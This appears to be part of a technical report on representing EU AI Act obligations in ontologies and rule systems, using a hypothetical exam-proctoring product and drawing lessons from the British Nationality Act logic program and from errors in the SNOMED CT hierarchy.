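NIST, the US standards institute, publishes crosswalks between its AI risk framework and other documents. Hernandez and colleagues describe these as less fine-grained than their own. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) has a machine-readable crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the Act. Such a crosswalk can help a company avoid collecting the same evidence three times, but the company would still have to establish what each row means before using it in a compliance rule.

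### What a presumption of conformity gives

Only one kind of link from a standard to a clause has legal force of its own. A European Commission draft of the standardisation request for the Act states the conditions, which a modeller could write like this:

```
system s is presumed to meet requirement r  if
    s conforms to standard h
    and the Official Journal has published a reference to h
    and h covers r
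```

ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet the second condition. Under the third, a standard on record-keeping gives no presumption about accuracy, even for a product that fully conforms to the standard.

The conclusion is also weaker than "s meets r". If a market surveillance authority tested Proctify and found that it raised false alarms for 9 percent of students with the darkest skin, the authority could use that evidence to challenge the presumption. A graph should therefore have separate relations for "presumed to meet" and "meets", or later queries will not distinguish them. A provider may ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in another way, so a shape that reported a violation whenever a product lacked a harmonised standard would be wrong.

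Harmonised standards may also leave open the thresholds that are hardest to set. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the Act classifies particular uses as high-risk, while the requirements and the likely standards apply to any AI system. In their example, speech recognition misunderstands some accents, and the acceptable level of risk may differ between ambulance dispatch and the assessment of primary school pupils. A general standard could require Proctify's provider to set a limit on the gap between groups without settling whether a limit of two points is strict enough.

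CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first of these standards, EN 18286:2026, which specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's implementing decision.

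The three months between those dates show why a link needs a date. In July BSI, the British standards body, described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". A company that copied this into its graph as an undated triple would have had a false record until October. The phrase is also too broad, because it refers to the whole Act. In the Commission's draft request, the presumption applies to Articles 9 to 15, whereas the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. A modeller should take the coverage of EN 18286 from the implementing decision and the standard itself, and enter it clause by clause.

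Conforming to EN 18286 would be evidence that Proctify's provider has orderly procedures, but it would not justify presuming that the training videos represent the students who take the exams. That presumption requires a harmonised standard that covers Article 10. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as part of a broader suite, but Golpayegani and colleagues note that the full set has not been published, although its deadline has passed.

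Access is another obstacle, because people usually have to pay to read standards. Hernandez and colleagues could make their graph only partly public, and they argue that fully open mappings would require an agreement between the Commission and the standards bodies on free access. The drafting process has also drawn criticism. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make development of the AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

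### Cross-references between laws

The Act is also linked to other laws, and these links can change what a word means. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) counts at least ten other EU instruments that may apply to an AI agent, depending on what it does and which data it handles. One is the Market Surveillance Regulation, which gives authorities their powers to inspect products. Under Article 74(1) of the AI Act, any reference to a "product" in that regulation includes AI systems that the Act covers.

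The provision supports only a one-way inclusion, from AI systems to products, and only for reading that one regulation. An exact match between "product" and "AI system" would be wrong because it works in both directions, so every product, even a toaster, would count as an AI system. Article 74(1) likewise makes "economic operator" include the operators named in Article 2(1) of the Act. A link of this type needs to record the narrower term, the wider term and the law in which the inclusion holds.

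Software can find some errors in recorded cross-references more easily than others. It can reject a reference to an article that does not exist, but a reference to the wrong existing article looks valid. A link may also connect the right two provisions but misstate the relationship between them.

A second reader who has not seen the original entry could catch some of these errors by working out the link again, starting from the other law. For Article 74(1), this reader would start from the Market Surveillance Regulation, work out how it connects to the AI Act, and then compare the answer with the entry. If the same person worked out the link both times, they might misread the law the same way twice.

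The method also starts from links that somebody has already recorded, and automated extraction tends to fail by leaving links out. *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) measured how well a program found the cross-references in two laws and assigned each to one of three types:

| | GDPR | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References in the text | 232 | 350 |
| Found correctly | 196 | 306 |
| Missed | 36 | 44 |
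| False references | 1 | 0 |
| Correct type, among those extracted | 92.89% | 95.42% |

Every reference the program extracted from the AI Act was real, but the program missed one in eight of the Act's references. Most of those it missed had an unusual form, such as "paragraphs 1 and 2" with no article number. It also misclassified some of the references it found. Overall, it found and correctly classified about 292 of the Act's 350 references, or 83 percent.

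Official data has gaps as well. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes a machine-readable record of which laws cite which. The training firm Tesseract Academy's *EU Law Cites More Than Its Own Citation Graph Records* (2026) compared this record with the texts of five EU laws and found that the record lacked 78 of 213 citations. It contained 93.8 percent of the citations in the GDPR but only 51.5 percent of those in the AI Act. The omissions were concentrated in annexes. Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that can make a system high-risk, so a compliance program that relied on the EUR-Lex record could miss one of these laws without reporting an error.

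## Representing obligations, exceptions and vague legal terms

Linking Proctify's training videos to Article 10 identifies a relevant provision, but not who must act, by when, or what happens if they fail. Similarly, after a reasoner classifies Proctify under Annex III, someone must still represent the resulting duties, their exceptions, and terms the Act does not define, such as "appropriate".

### Duties and permissions

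Description logic has no separate way to express that something ought to be the case. When a modeller wrote that every AI system has a risk control, the reasoner inferred that Proctify had one, without identifying it. A legal duty, however, stays in force even when nobody fulfils it. Deontic logic adds operators for duties and permissions.

| Operator | Meaning | Example from the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
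| O p | p is obligatory | A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt documents its reasons before selling it |
| F p | p is forbidden | A company sells a school a system that infers students' emotions, with no medical or safety reason |
| P p | p is permitted | A provider uses sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions |

Logicians usually define prohibition (F) and permission (P) from obligation (O). F p means O ¬p (p must not be the case), and P p means ¬O ¬p. In the standard theory, O p is true if p holds in every situation where all parties meet their duties. Parties may fail to meet their duties in the actual situation, so p does not follow from O p. A breach is the combination of O p and ¬p, for example when the provider has to document its reasons and has not done so.

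An ontology can provide names for legal concepts. LKIF Core, an OWL ontology of basic legal concepts, has classes for norms such as obligations and permissions, but the modeller still has to specify what would fulfil or breach each duty.

Some legal permissions are more than the absence of a ban, because they make an exception to a ban in another law and impose duties of their own. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act contains a new Article 4a, which affects Proctify's bias tests. To compare false alarms by skin tone, the provider may have to process data that reveals students' racial or ethnic origin, which the GDPR generally prohibits. Article 4a lets the provider of a high-risk system do this where it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, if six conditions hold. For example, synthetic or anonymised data must not be enough, and the provider must delete the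 sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a gives a similar permission but states that it creates no obligation to look for bias. Proctify's classification therefore determines whether the Act requires the provider to examine the data for bias or merely allows it to use sensitive data to do so.

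### Deadlines and breaches

Some duties apply only after a particular event. Article 5(3) sets out a short sequence of such duties for police who use live facial recognition in public places.

| Event | Duty or permission |
| --- | --- |
| Police plan to use the system | They must first get authorisation from a court or an independent authority |
| A duly justified emergency arises | They may start without authorisation, but must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest |
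| The authority refuses | They must stop immediately and delete the data and results |

A program with reliable timestamps can show that a request made after 25 hours was late, but not that one made after 20 hours was on time, because the police may have had no good reason to wait that long.

A formal rule must also specify whether a duty continues after its deadline. Article 6(5) gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to provide guidelines on classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, and only as a draft for consultation. A program that deleted the duty at the deadline would have stopped reporting that the guidelines were still due. The risk management duty in Article 9 has no single deadline, because the process must run throughout the product's life. A provider that suspended the process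 for six months could not cure the breach by restarting it.

Duties that depend on a breach cause trouble for standard deontic logic, as the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963. His puzzle can be adapted to a provider that considers its product exempt from the high-risk category:

1. The provider ought to document its reasons: O d.
2. It ought to be that, if the provider documents its reasons, it registers the product as exempt: O(d → r).
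3. If the provider does not document its reasons, it ought not to register the product as exempt: ¬d → O ¬r.
4. The provider does not document its reasons: ¬d.

Lines 1 and 2 simplify Article 6(4), and line 3 is a rule that a cautious company might adopt. Lines 1 and 2 imply O r, while lines 3 and 4 imply O ¬r. The standard theory does not allow both obligations, so a sensible set of rules becomes contradictory as soon as someone breaks one. This is a serious defect in a logic for compliance software, which has to keep working after a breach.

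One solution is to make the company's rule a fallback that applies only when the provider has breached the duty to document. The program then reports the breach, suspends the duty to register, and tells the provider not to register until it has written down its reasons.

### Article 6(3) as ranked rules

Exceptions require a ranking too. Under Article 6(2), an AI system listed in Annex III is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, and applies that exemption where the system meets any of four conditions:

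- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions.

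These layers fit naturally into defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats them. The Act's own wording supplies the ranking. The exemption applies "by derogation from paragraph 2", and the profiling provision applies "notwithstanding the first subparagraph". In the notation below, `=>` means "normally implies":

```
annex:      AnnexIIISystem(x)                      =>  HighRisk(x)
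filter:     AnnexIIISystem(x), MeetsCondition(x)   =>  not HighRisk(x)
profiling:  AnnexIIISystem(x), ProfilesPeople(x)   =>  HighRisk(x)

filter     beats  annex
profiling  beats  filter
```

The program finds every rule whose conditions the facts satisfy. If these rules lead to opposite conclusions, it discards any that conflict with a stronger one. If two conflicting rules remain because neither is stronger, it draws no conclusion.

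Proctify in its ordinary form seems to meet none of the four conditions, because it raises an alarm before any human has made a judgement. The instructor's review does not change this, since under the European Commission's draft guidelines a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement.

Suppose the provider redesigns the product so that a human proctor watches the exam, records a suspicion, and only then runs Proctify to confirm or reject it. The draft guidelines give an almost identical tool as an example of an exempt system, because it improves the result of a completed human activity. The table adds facts about the redesigned product one at a time, keeping all the earlier ones.

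| Fact added | Rules that apply | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is an AI system | None | No conclusion |
| Its purpose falls under point 3(d) of Annex III | `annex` | High-risk |
| It only checks suspicions that a proctor has already recorded | `annex`, `filter` | Not high-risk |
| It profiles students | `annex`, `filter`, `profiling` | High-risk |

Standard description logic cannot reproduce this sequence, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If a modeller wrote `annex` and `filter` as ordinary inclusions, the redesigned Proctify would be both high-risk and not high-risk, which makes the ontology inconsistent. The modeller could avoid the contradiction by building the exceptions into one definition:

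```
HighRiskUnderAnnexIII  equivalent to
    AnnexIIISystem and (ProfilingSystem or not ExemptTask)
```

With this definition, a reasoner cannot infer whether Proctify is high-risk from its purpose alone, because the purpose does not establish whether the task is exempt. New facts can change the verdict from unknown to either high-risk or not high-risk, but cannot reverse it after that. The definition is logically sound, but it omits the Act's presumption that an Annex III system is high-risk until the provider establishes an exemption.

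Ranked rules are also easier to extend. Article 6(6) allows the Commission to add conditions, each of which would need only one new rule for `MeetsCondition`. The draft guidelines deny the exemption to a component of a larger system if the combined output materially influences an individual decision. Proctify's provider therefore could not gain the exemption by selling its gaze tracker and its alarm module as two harmless products. A modeller can represent this limit by adding one rule that beats `filter`, without changing the other three rules.

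The last row of the table depends on whether the redesigned Proctify profiles students, which lawyers could dispute. The draft guidelines define profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour. The redesigned Proctify analyses video of a student to judge whether their behaviour is consistent with cheating, which seems to fit. But the Commission's exempt example does much the same with keystrokes and mouse movements, and the draft does not explain why that is not profiling. Anyone who recorded the example as profiling would get the opposite verdict from the Commission's. The ranking of the rules is clear, but it does not determine whether a system should be recorded as profiling.

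### The British Nationality Act as a program

The rules above treat the redesigned Proctify as exempt when nobody has recorded anything about profiling, because the `profiling` rule then does not apply. Programmers who worked on a British statute in the 1980s met a similar problem.

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 Act into the kind of logic used by the programming language Prolog. Tiscornia (1995), in *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*, counts this among the first and best-known projects to put legislation into logic. A Prolog program consists of rules with one conclusion and any number of conditions. A simplified version of the rule for citizenship by birth looks like this:

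```
x becomes a citizen on date d under section 1(1)
    if  x was born in the UK on d
    and the Act was in force on d
    and on d, a parent of x was a citizen or settled in the UK
```

The program works backwards from a question. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, it looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each condition. It prompts the user for missing facts, such as Peter's date of birth, and uses other rules to work out whether his father was a citizen. The user can ask why the program needs a fact or how it reached an answer, and it displays the rules involved. Because the rules resemble the text of the statute, a lawyer can compare the two.

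For exceptions, the program uses negation as failure: if it cannot show that an exception applies, it assumes that it does not. This worked for most of the Act but failed for abandoned babies. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the UK as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A direct translation requires this condition:

```
not [ the baby was not born to a qualifying parent ]
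```

If both occurrences of "not" are ordinary negation, they cancel out, and someone has to prove that the baby had a qualifying parent. If both mean "the program cannot prove", the program cannot prove that the unknown parents qualified, so it concludes that the baby was not born to a qualifying parent and denies citizenship. The statute is meant to grant citizenship when the parents are unknown. To get that result, the outer "not" has to mean a failure to prove, and the inner one has to mean positive evidence that neither parent qualified. The researchers found no satisfactory general solution, so the program prompts the user for the negative facts.

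The choice between the two kinds of negation depends on who loses under the law when evidence is missing. British law presumes in the abandoned baby's favour, but the AI Act puts the burden on Proctify's provider, which must document its claim to an exemption. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that document has to explain why the system does not profile people. A modeller should therefore add a condition to `filter` that requires a recorded finding of no profiling, so that a blank field leaves the redesigned Proctify in the high-risk category.

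Later evidence can overturn a default conclusion. Sergot and colleagues note that someone might identify the baby's parents years later and find that neither qualified. The program would then withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen. They found no provision in the statute for this case, so it was unclear whether a child who had grown up British would lose citizenship. For an AI product, the same gap would leave it unclear whether a provider that discovers profiling in 2029 had been in breach since the first sale.

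The translation proceeded by trial and error. The researchers first treated "x is a parent of y" as a permanent fact. Then they reached a section that lets an illegitimate child become legitimate when the parents marry, which changes who counts as the child's father. They had to add a date to the relation and revise every rule that used it. Phrases such as "would have done so but for his having died" required separate sets of rules for the living and the dead, a task they describe as extremely tedious.

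They also chose a favourable statute. The Nationality Act was relatively self-contained, and it had no case law when they began in 1983. They ran only a limited number of tests, never intended to build a fully working system, and distinguished their project from the much harder task of simulating legal reasoning. The AI Act is harder to encode. For instance, it takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, so a court ruling on data protection could change which exam software is high-risk.

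### Open texture

The Nationality Act has vague terms too, such as "good character" and sufficient knowledge of English. Sergot and colleagues found them only at the lowest level of detail, below concrete questions about dates and places of birth. They left these terms as conditions in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, points out that this avoids representing such concepts at all.

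A more precise definition would not entirely remove the problem. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" in the 1940s for the possibility that, however carefully we define an empirical concept, a case will arise that we did not anticipate. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but whether it covers a toy car or roller skates is less clear, and someone has to decide by considering the rule's purpose.

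"Significant risk" in Article 6(3) looks like a term of this kind. The Act provides no numerical limit that a modeller could substitute for it, such as a maximum probability of a false accusation. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that meets one of the four conditions may count as posing no significant risk even if some risks remain, with no separate assessment of how large they are.

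This makes the rule easier to encode, but moves the vagueness into the conditions. The draft gives clear examples for "narrow procedural task". Sorting school applications by the grade applied for qualifies, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", or scoring them, does not, because it involves a value judgement. A tool that sorts Proctify's alarms for the instructor would be procedural if it sorted them by time, but not if it ranked them by seriousness. Grouping the alarms under "left the room", "looked away" and "other person present" is harder to classify. The categories are fixed in advance, but putting a brief glance under "looked away" involves interpreting what the student did.

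The draft also states that the four conditions must be read narrowly, and in light of whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision. A program that only matched a task against a list of approved examples would not check for this influence. A sorting tool that seemed procedural could still determine which students came under investigation if instructors opened only the group marked "left the room".

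"Appropriate" is even harder to encode, because no list of conditions can replace it. Articles 9 and 10 both use the word for the measures a provider must take, and what is appropriate depends on the product's purpose. A two-point gap in false alarms might be tolerable in a weekly quiz that students can retake, but not in an exam that determines who may practise medicine. Encoding "appropriate" as a two-point limit would apply the same standard to every product.

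The text around the word does contain some structure that a program can use. Under Article 9(5), a provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, apply controls where appropriate to risks it cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. If Proctify's provider had recorded only a training course for instructors as its response to the darker-skin risk, a program could prompt it to explain why it had not changed the design. If the provider replied that training the model on better videos was not feasible, a person would have to judge whether that was true.

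### Questions for a named person

A formal rule can leave each of these judgements as a question and record who answered it. For the redesigned Proctify, one answer might look like this:

```
ex:finding_12  a  ex:LegalFinding ;
    ex:question   ex:improves_completed_human_activity ;
    ex:answer     true ;
    ex:reason     "Proctor records a suspicion before running the tool." ;
    ex:decidedBy  ex:head_of_compliance ;
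    ex:basedOn    ex:user_manual_v4 ;
    ex:date       "2027-10-04"^^xsd:date .
```

One objection is that the people now do all the difficult work, and Article 6(3) supports this objection. Classifying a system under Annex III takes six yes-or-no answers: one about its purpose, one about each of the four conditions, and one about profiling. Of the 64 possible combinations of answers, 32 put the system outside Annex III, 17 make it high-risk, and 15 make it exempt. The rules classify all 64 correctly, but a lawyer with the six answers could classify the system in a few seconds.

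The program is more useful when there are many findings and the product keeps changing. If version 5 of the manual tells proctors to let Proctify raise alarms automatically, the program can follow the `basedOn` link and suspend the finding. The exemption then no longer applies, the verdict is high-risk again, and the duties in Articles 9 and 11 apply again if the rules for Annex III are in force.

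The program can also avoid unnecessary questions. Sergot and colleagues' system does not ask whether an abandoned baby's parents qualified until it has established that someone has identified both parents. Similarly, nobody has to decide whether a cafeteria camera performs a "narrow procedural task" if its purpose is not listed in Annex III.

A provider that claims an exemption from high-risk status must still document its assessment. The draft guidelines require four items: the system's intended purpose, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why it does not profile people. A SHACL shape can test whether all four are present and dated before the first sale. The provider must also register the system in the EU database, and a program can detect a missing registration.

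The exemption depends on the provider's own signed assessment, and a provider has a financial reason to find its product exempt because it then avoids the high-risk duties. A market surveillance authority can request the document, reassess the product, and impose a penalty if the provider misclassified it to avoid the rules. A modeller can represent this with the same method as before, by ranking an authority's finding above the provider's. Until an authority has assessed the product, the label "exempt according to the provider" is more accurate than "exempt".

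### Three encodings of one exemption

People also have to interpret a provision before they can write the rule, and careful readers can encode the same text differently. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance guide that sets out to apply the Commission's draft guidelines, exempts a system only if it avoids significant risk and also meets at least one of the four conditions. The draft guidelines themselves treat a condition as enough. A third reader might take the conditions as mere examples and exempt any system without significant risk. For an Annex III system that does not profile people, the three encodings give these results:

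| Significant risk? | Condition met? | A condition is enough | Both are necessary | Absence of significant risk is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yes | Yes | Exempt | High-risk | High-risk |
| No | No | High-risk | High-risk | Exempt |
| Yes | No | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

The three readings agree in only two of the four cases. The redesigned Proctify could be one of the disputed cases, because it meets a condition but might still lead a proctor to accuse an innocent student. The Commission's reading fits the text best, because under Article 6(3) the exemption "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". But the Commission's guidelines are only a draft, and a court could disagree with them.

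None of these encodings contains a programming error, so testing each one against its author's own understanding would find nothing wrong. Running the same cases through all three reveals the disagreement. A team can find such disagreements before writing any software by having two people encode a provision separately and compare their results on every combination of answers.

LegalRuleML, an XML-based OASIS standard, can store competing interpretations of a provision along with their sources. It also has elements for obligations and permissions, and for one rule overriding another. A company could store both the stricter and the more lenient reading of Article 6(3) and ask a lawyer to review only the products for which the two readings give different results.

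## Errors in the class hierarchy: evidence from medicine

A program applies the ranked rules for Article 6(3) only after placing a product in Annex III, and that placement depends on links from narrower classes to broader ones. One missing or wrong link can therefore change the verdict even when the rules are sound. AI ontologies are too new and too little used to show how much damage such errors do. Medicine has a longer record because health services already use SNOMED CT, a very large ontology, to store and search patient data.

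SNOMED CT is a clinical terminology used in more than 80 countries. It gives each disease, procedure, body part and substance a code, so that two hospitals can record the same diagnosis in the same way. Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), in *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*, count more than 378,000 concepts and 1.33 million relationships in the December 2025 international edition, which is over 800 times as many concepts as AIRO and VAIR have classes. SNOMED International, which owns SNOMED CT, builds the hierarchy with a reasoner and an extended version of EL, the small description logic with `and` and `some`. This makes SNOMED CT the largest available test of the method that would place Proctify in Annex III.

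### Stated definitions and inferred links

Authors enter only some of the links in the hierarchy. Under SNOMED International's *Authoring* guidance, the author of a concept states a general parent and all the attributes that express the concept's meaning. The reasoner then works out the nearest broader concepts. López-García and Schulz (2016), in *Structural Patterns under X-Rays*, use a kidney tumour as an example:

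```
NeoplasmOfKidney  equivalent to
    NeoplasticDisease
    and (findingSite some KidneyStructure)
    and (associatedMorphology some Neoplasm)
```

The reasoner infers that a kidney tumour is a kidney disease, though no author has written this, because a tumour is a disease and this one is in the kidney. SNOMED CT therefore exists in two versions, a stated one that its authors edit and an inferred one that most applications use.

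The inference works only if the broader concept has a full definition as well. In the January 2015 release, López-García and Schulz found an operation that removes a small bone from the middle ear and revises an earlier repair of the eardrum. The reasoner didn't place it under the concept for revising an eardrum repair, where it belongs, because that concept lacked a full definition, probably by mistake. Someone who inspected only the operation's own entry would not have found the cause.

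Wrong links are also hard to notice. SNOMED CT has no disjointness axioms, so a link an author enters cannot contradict anything else in the hierarchy. If an author classified the kidney tumour as a kind of surgical instrument, the reasoner would report no error.

### Parts, roles and borrowed categories

Some of the clearest examples of bad links come from *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008), an early audit by researchers at a Hungarian research institute that was considering SNOMED CT for the national health service. They compared parts of the January 2006 release with DOLCE, a general ontology that separates objects, processes and roles. Because they chose concepts that were likely to be wrong, their examples show which errors existed but not how common they were.

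One error was to classify a part of something as a kind of it. The hierarchy placed haemin under haemoglobin, although haemin is a constituent of haemoglobin. Because a subclass inherits whatever is true of its whole parent class, this placement implies that haemin is a protein, which it is not. An AI vocabulary would repeat the error if it placed gaze trackers under exam-monitoring systems because Proctify contains one. Every gaze tracker, including one that helps a paralysed person type, would then count as an exam-monitoring system.

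Another error was to confuse a thing with the role it plays. SNOMED CT placed alcoholic drinks under both ethyl alcohol and central depressants. But a drink only contains alcohol, and alcohol acts as a depressant only in relation to a person who consumes it. SNOMED CT also placed "smoker", a person, under a finding about smoking behaviour. In AIRO's terms, the equivalent would be making `University` a subclass of `Deployer`. The university that uses Proctify is a deployer, but this subclass link would also impose a deployer's duties on universities that use no AI.

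The audit also found "pneumonia in other diseases classified elsewhere", copied from a disease classification. A reader of that classification can look up the diseases the phrase refers to, but in SNOMED CT "elsewhere" refers to nothing. The "non-technical" risks category in IBM's AI Risk Atlas would have the same problem if copied, because those risks are hard to identify without the technical categories beside them.

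SNOMED International has since withdrawn many of the borrowed categories. Lee and colleagues report that it had withdrawn 9,011 concepts by December 2025 because they derived from classifications.

SNOMED CT has a workaround that avoids treating a part of an organ as a kind of that organ. SNOMED International's *Anatomical Concept Model* describes three concepts for each organ. For the heart, "entire heart" covers whole hearts, "heart part" covers parts such as the mitral valve, and "heart structure" covers both. The site of a mitral valve disorder is a heart structure, so the reasoner can classify it as a heart disorder without inferring that a valve is a heart.

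Authors have also applied this scheme to tissue that is not part of the organ. They classified the tissue around the kidney as a "kidney structure" so that an abscess there would count as a renal abscess. SNOMED International says that this practice introduced "undesirable variation and arbitrariness" and plans to remove it. The terminology records some part-of relations directly, but they are incomplete and the reasoner does not use them.

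Héja and colleagues wanted a deeper change, which was to rebuild SNOMED CT under a general ontology such as DOLCE. A decade later this had not happened, according to *SNOMED CT standard ontology based on the ontology for general medical science*. There were also smaller inconsistencies in the tags, such as "(disorder)", that end each concept's full name and should match its branch of the hierarchy. *Mismatches between major subhierarchies and semantic tags in SNOMED CT* examined every release from January 2003 to January 2017 and found concepts with the wrong tag in almost all of them. The number of mismatches rose from the July 2012 release on.

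### What one missing link does to a query

*Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how much errors in the hierarchy harm one common task, finding all the patients with a given diagnosis.

The researchers used the records of about 7 million people in the United States who had been tested for COVID-19 or diagnosed with it or another acute respiratory illness. The records contain 567 million diagnosis entries. Many entries used billing codes, so they translated these into SNOMED CT and dropped any without a match.

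The errors came from earlier audits. Experts in six studies had confirmed 812 missing subclass links, of which 368 were no longer missing in the September 2023 US edition. Of the rest, Hao and colleagues kept the 407 that concerned findings or procedures. They also had 67 links that a physician had confirmed were wrong, 48 of which were still present.

A query for a diagnosis returns everyone with that code or any narrower one. If a link is missing, the query overlooks every patient whose only relevant code lies below the gap. Osteoarthritis is a form of arthritis, but SNOMED CT had no link from "osteoarthritis of knee" to "arthritis of knee". A query for arthritis of the knee found 47,552 patients. With the link, it would have found 660,907. Recall, the share of the right patients that a query finds, was therefore:

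47,552 / 660,907 ≈ 0.072, or about 7 percent

The query missed 613,355 people without reporting an error. A researcher might not notice, because the 47,552 patients it found are enough for a study. But they are not a random sample of people with knee arthritis, because the query left out those whose only relevant diagnosis was osteoarthritis. A drug that worked only for other forms of the disease would therefore look more effective than it is.

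The table shows four of the missing links. The last two columns average the recall over the broader class in the link and all the classes above it. The simple average counts each class equally, while the pooled average adds up the patients first, so large classes dominate it.

| Missing link | Patients found | Patients who belong | Recall | Simple average | Pooled average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
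| Lesion of joint → finding of lesion | 2,165 | 1,605,587 | 0.1% | 66.7% | 90.5% |
| Osteoarthritis of knee → arthritis of knee | 47,552 | 660,907 | 7.2% | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| Abrasion of pelvic region → superficial injury of pelvic region | 4 | 4,616 | 0.1% | 94.4% | 99.99% |
| Infected traumatic blister of trunk → traumatic blister | 29,808 | 29,885 | 99.7% | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Wrong links reduce precision, the share of returned patients who belong in the result. SNOMED CT classified "finding of thought content" as a type of "disturbance in content of thought", although a finding about someone's thoughts need not be a disturbance. A query for the disturbance returned 212,681 patients, but would have returned eight without the wrong link.

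One reversed link in SNOMED CT made queries both miss patients and return patients who didn't belong. Toxic metabolic encephalopathy, a brain disorder, is a type of toxic encephalopathy, but SNOMED CT placed it above the broader concept. As a result, a query for toxic encephalopathy found only 35 percent of its patients, and a query for toxic metabolic encephalopathy returned 192,904 patients instead of 153,319.

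Most of the errors barely affect queries on broad categories. Hao and colleagues describe 20 errors in detail, and the pooled average stays above 95 percent for 19 of them. A broad category has so many patients that losing a few thousand makes little difference. A concept can also have several parents, so a patient missing from one branch may still be counted through another. Someone counting all patients with a joint disease could probably ignore the knee error, but it would matter in a study of knees.

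Their significance tests add little to these figures. The tests compare the median recall with a perfect score of 1 and give p-values below 0.001, but a missing link can only lower recall, so any differences had to be in the same direction. The sizes of the losses are more useful and vary greatly. For 16 of the 48 wrong links, the queries returned no patients, so the error affected nobody in the data.

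The 407 missing links are also not a representative sample. The experts reviewed links that automated methods had proposed, mostly from the wording of concept names, so the sample excludes links these methods cannot detect. The total number of errors is probably much larger. One of the earlier studies generated 3,228 candidate missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100, which suggests that this method alone found nearly 2,900 real ones.

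### The same gap in an AI vocabulary

Suppose that VAIR's maintainers add a purpose for detecting phones during tests but forget to place it under the existing purpose for detecting prohibited behaviour. Later they add two narrower purposes below it, for detection by camera and by radio signal. Annex III covers products with any of these three purposes, but if a provider chooses one of the new terms, a reasoner will not infer that the product is an exam-monitoring system, which in effect exempts it.

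The reasoner would not flag this gap, because leaving these products off its list of Annex III systems creates no contradiction. SHACL shapes that target Annex III systems would also skip the products, so the validator would not report any missing risk controls or technical documentation for them.

People are more likely to notice a wrong link than a missing one. If someone filed the analysis of faces as a kind of biometric identification, Proctify would match Golpayegani's definition for point 1(a), and its provider would have reason to complain. A provider whose product is wrongly left off the list has no such reason, and a regulator who relies on the query will not know that the product is missing. Missing links therefore deserve more of a maintainer's attention, even though wrong ones will draw more complaints.

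Broad queries may be less resilient for AI products than they are in medicine. `AnnexIIISystem` is a broad class, but a product usually enters it through a single category, so if that link is missing, no other link places the product in the class. The 7 percent figure from medicine also does not apply to AI products. It is low because osteoarthritis is by far the most common form of knee arthritis in the records. Nobody has a comparable set of AI products described in VAIR on which to measure the loss.

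A link can also be correct in general but wrong for a particular purpose. *Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* recommends using the hierarchy to select patients but warns that a researcher may not want all the subtypes. For example, gestational diabetes is a kind of diabetes, but a study of lifelong illness might exclude it. Similarly, point 5(b) of Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that assess creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. If a vocabulary classed fraud checks on loan applicants as credit assessment, the link might suit a bank's own catalogue but give the wrong legal result.

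### Checks and their cost

SNOMED International runs automated checks before each release. Lee and colleagues describe a validation tool with over 200 scripts. SNOMED International's *Pre-release validation* guidance includes tests that identifiers are unique and that each description refers to an existing concept. These checks catch damaged files and format violations. They would not have caught the knee error, because both concepts were well formed and only the link between them was missing.

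Auditors look for missing links by comparing the names of concepts. If "osteoarthritis" is already listed as a kind of arthritis, then "osteoarthritis of knee" probably belongs below "arthritis of knee". A program can generate thousands of such suggestions, but someone with medical knowledge has to accept or reject each one.

Auditors can also look for definitions that do not follow the usual pattern. López-García and Schulz replaced the specific values in each definition with their general type and found 852 patterns across more than 300,000 concepts. Only one concept used each of 261 of these patterns. The oddities included three similar deaths that authors had modelled with three different relations:

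```
DeathByFire            causativeAgent   Fire
DeathFromOverwork      associatedWith   Overwork
DeathByElectrocution   dueTo            ExposureToElectricCurrent
```

A query that followed only `dueTo` would miss the fire and the overwork. Golpayegani and colleagues could run the same comparison on AI records and might find that some providers attach a bias test to the system and others to the model.

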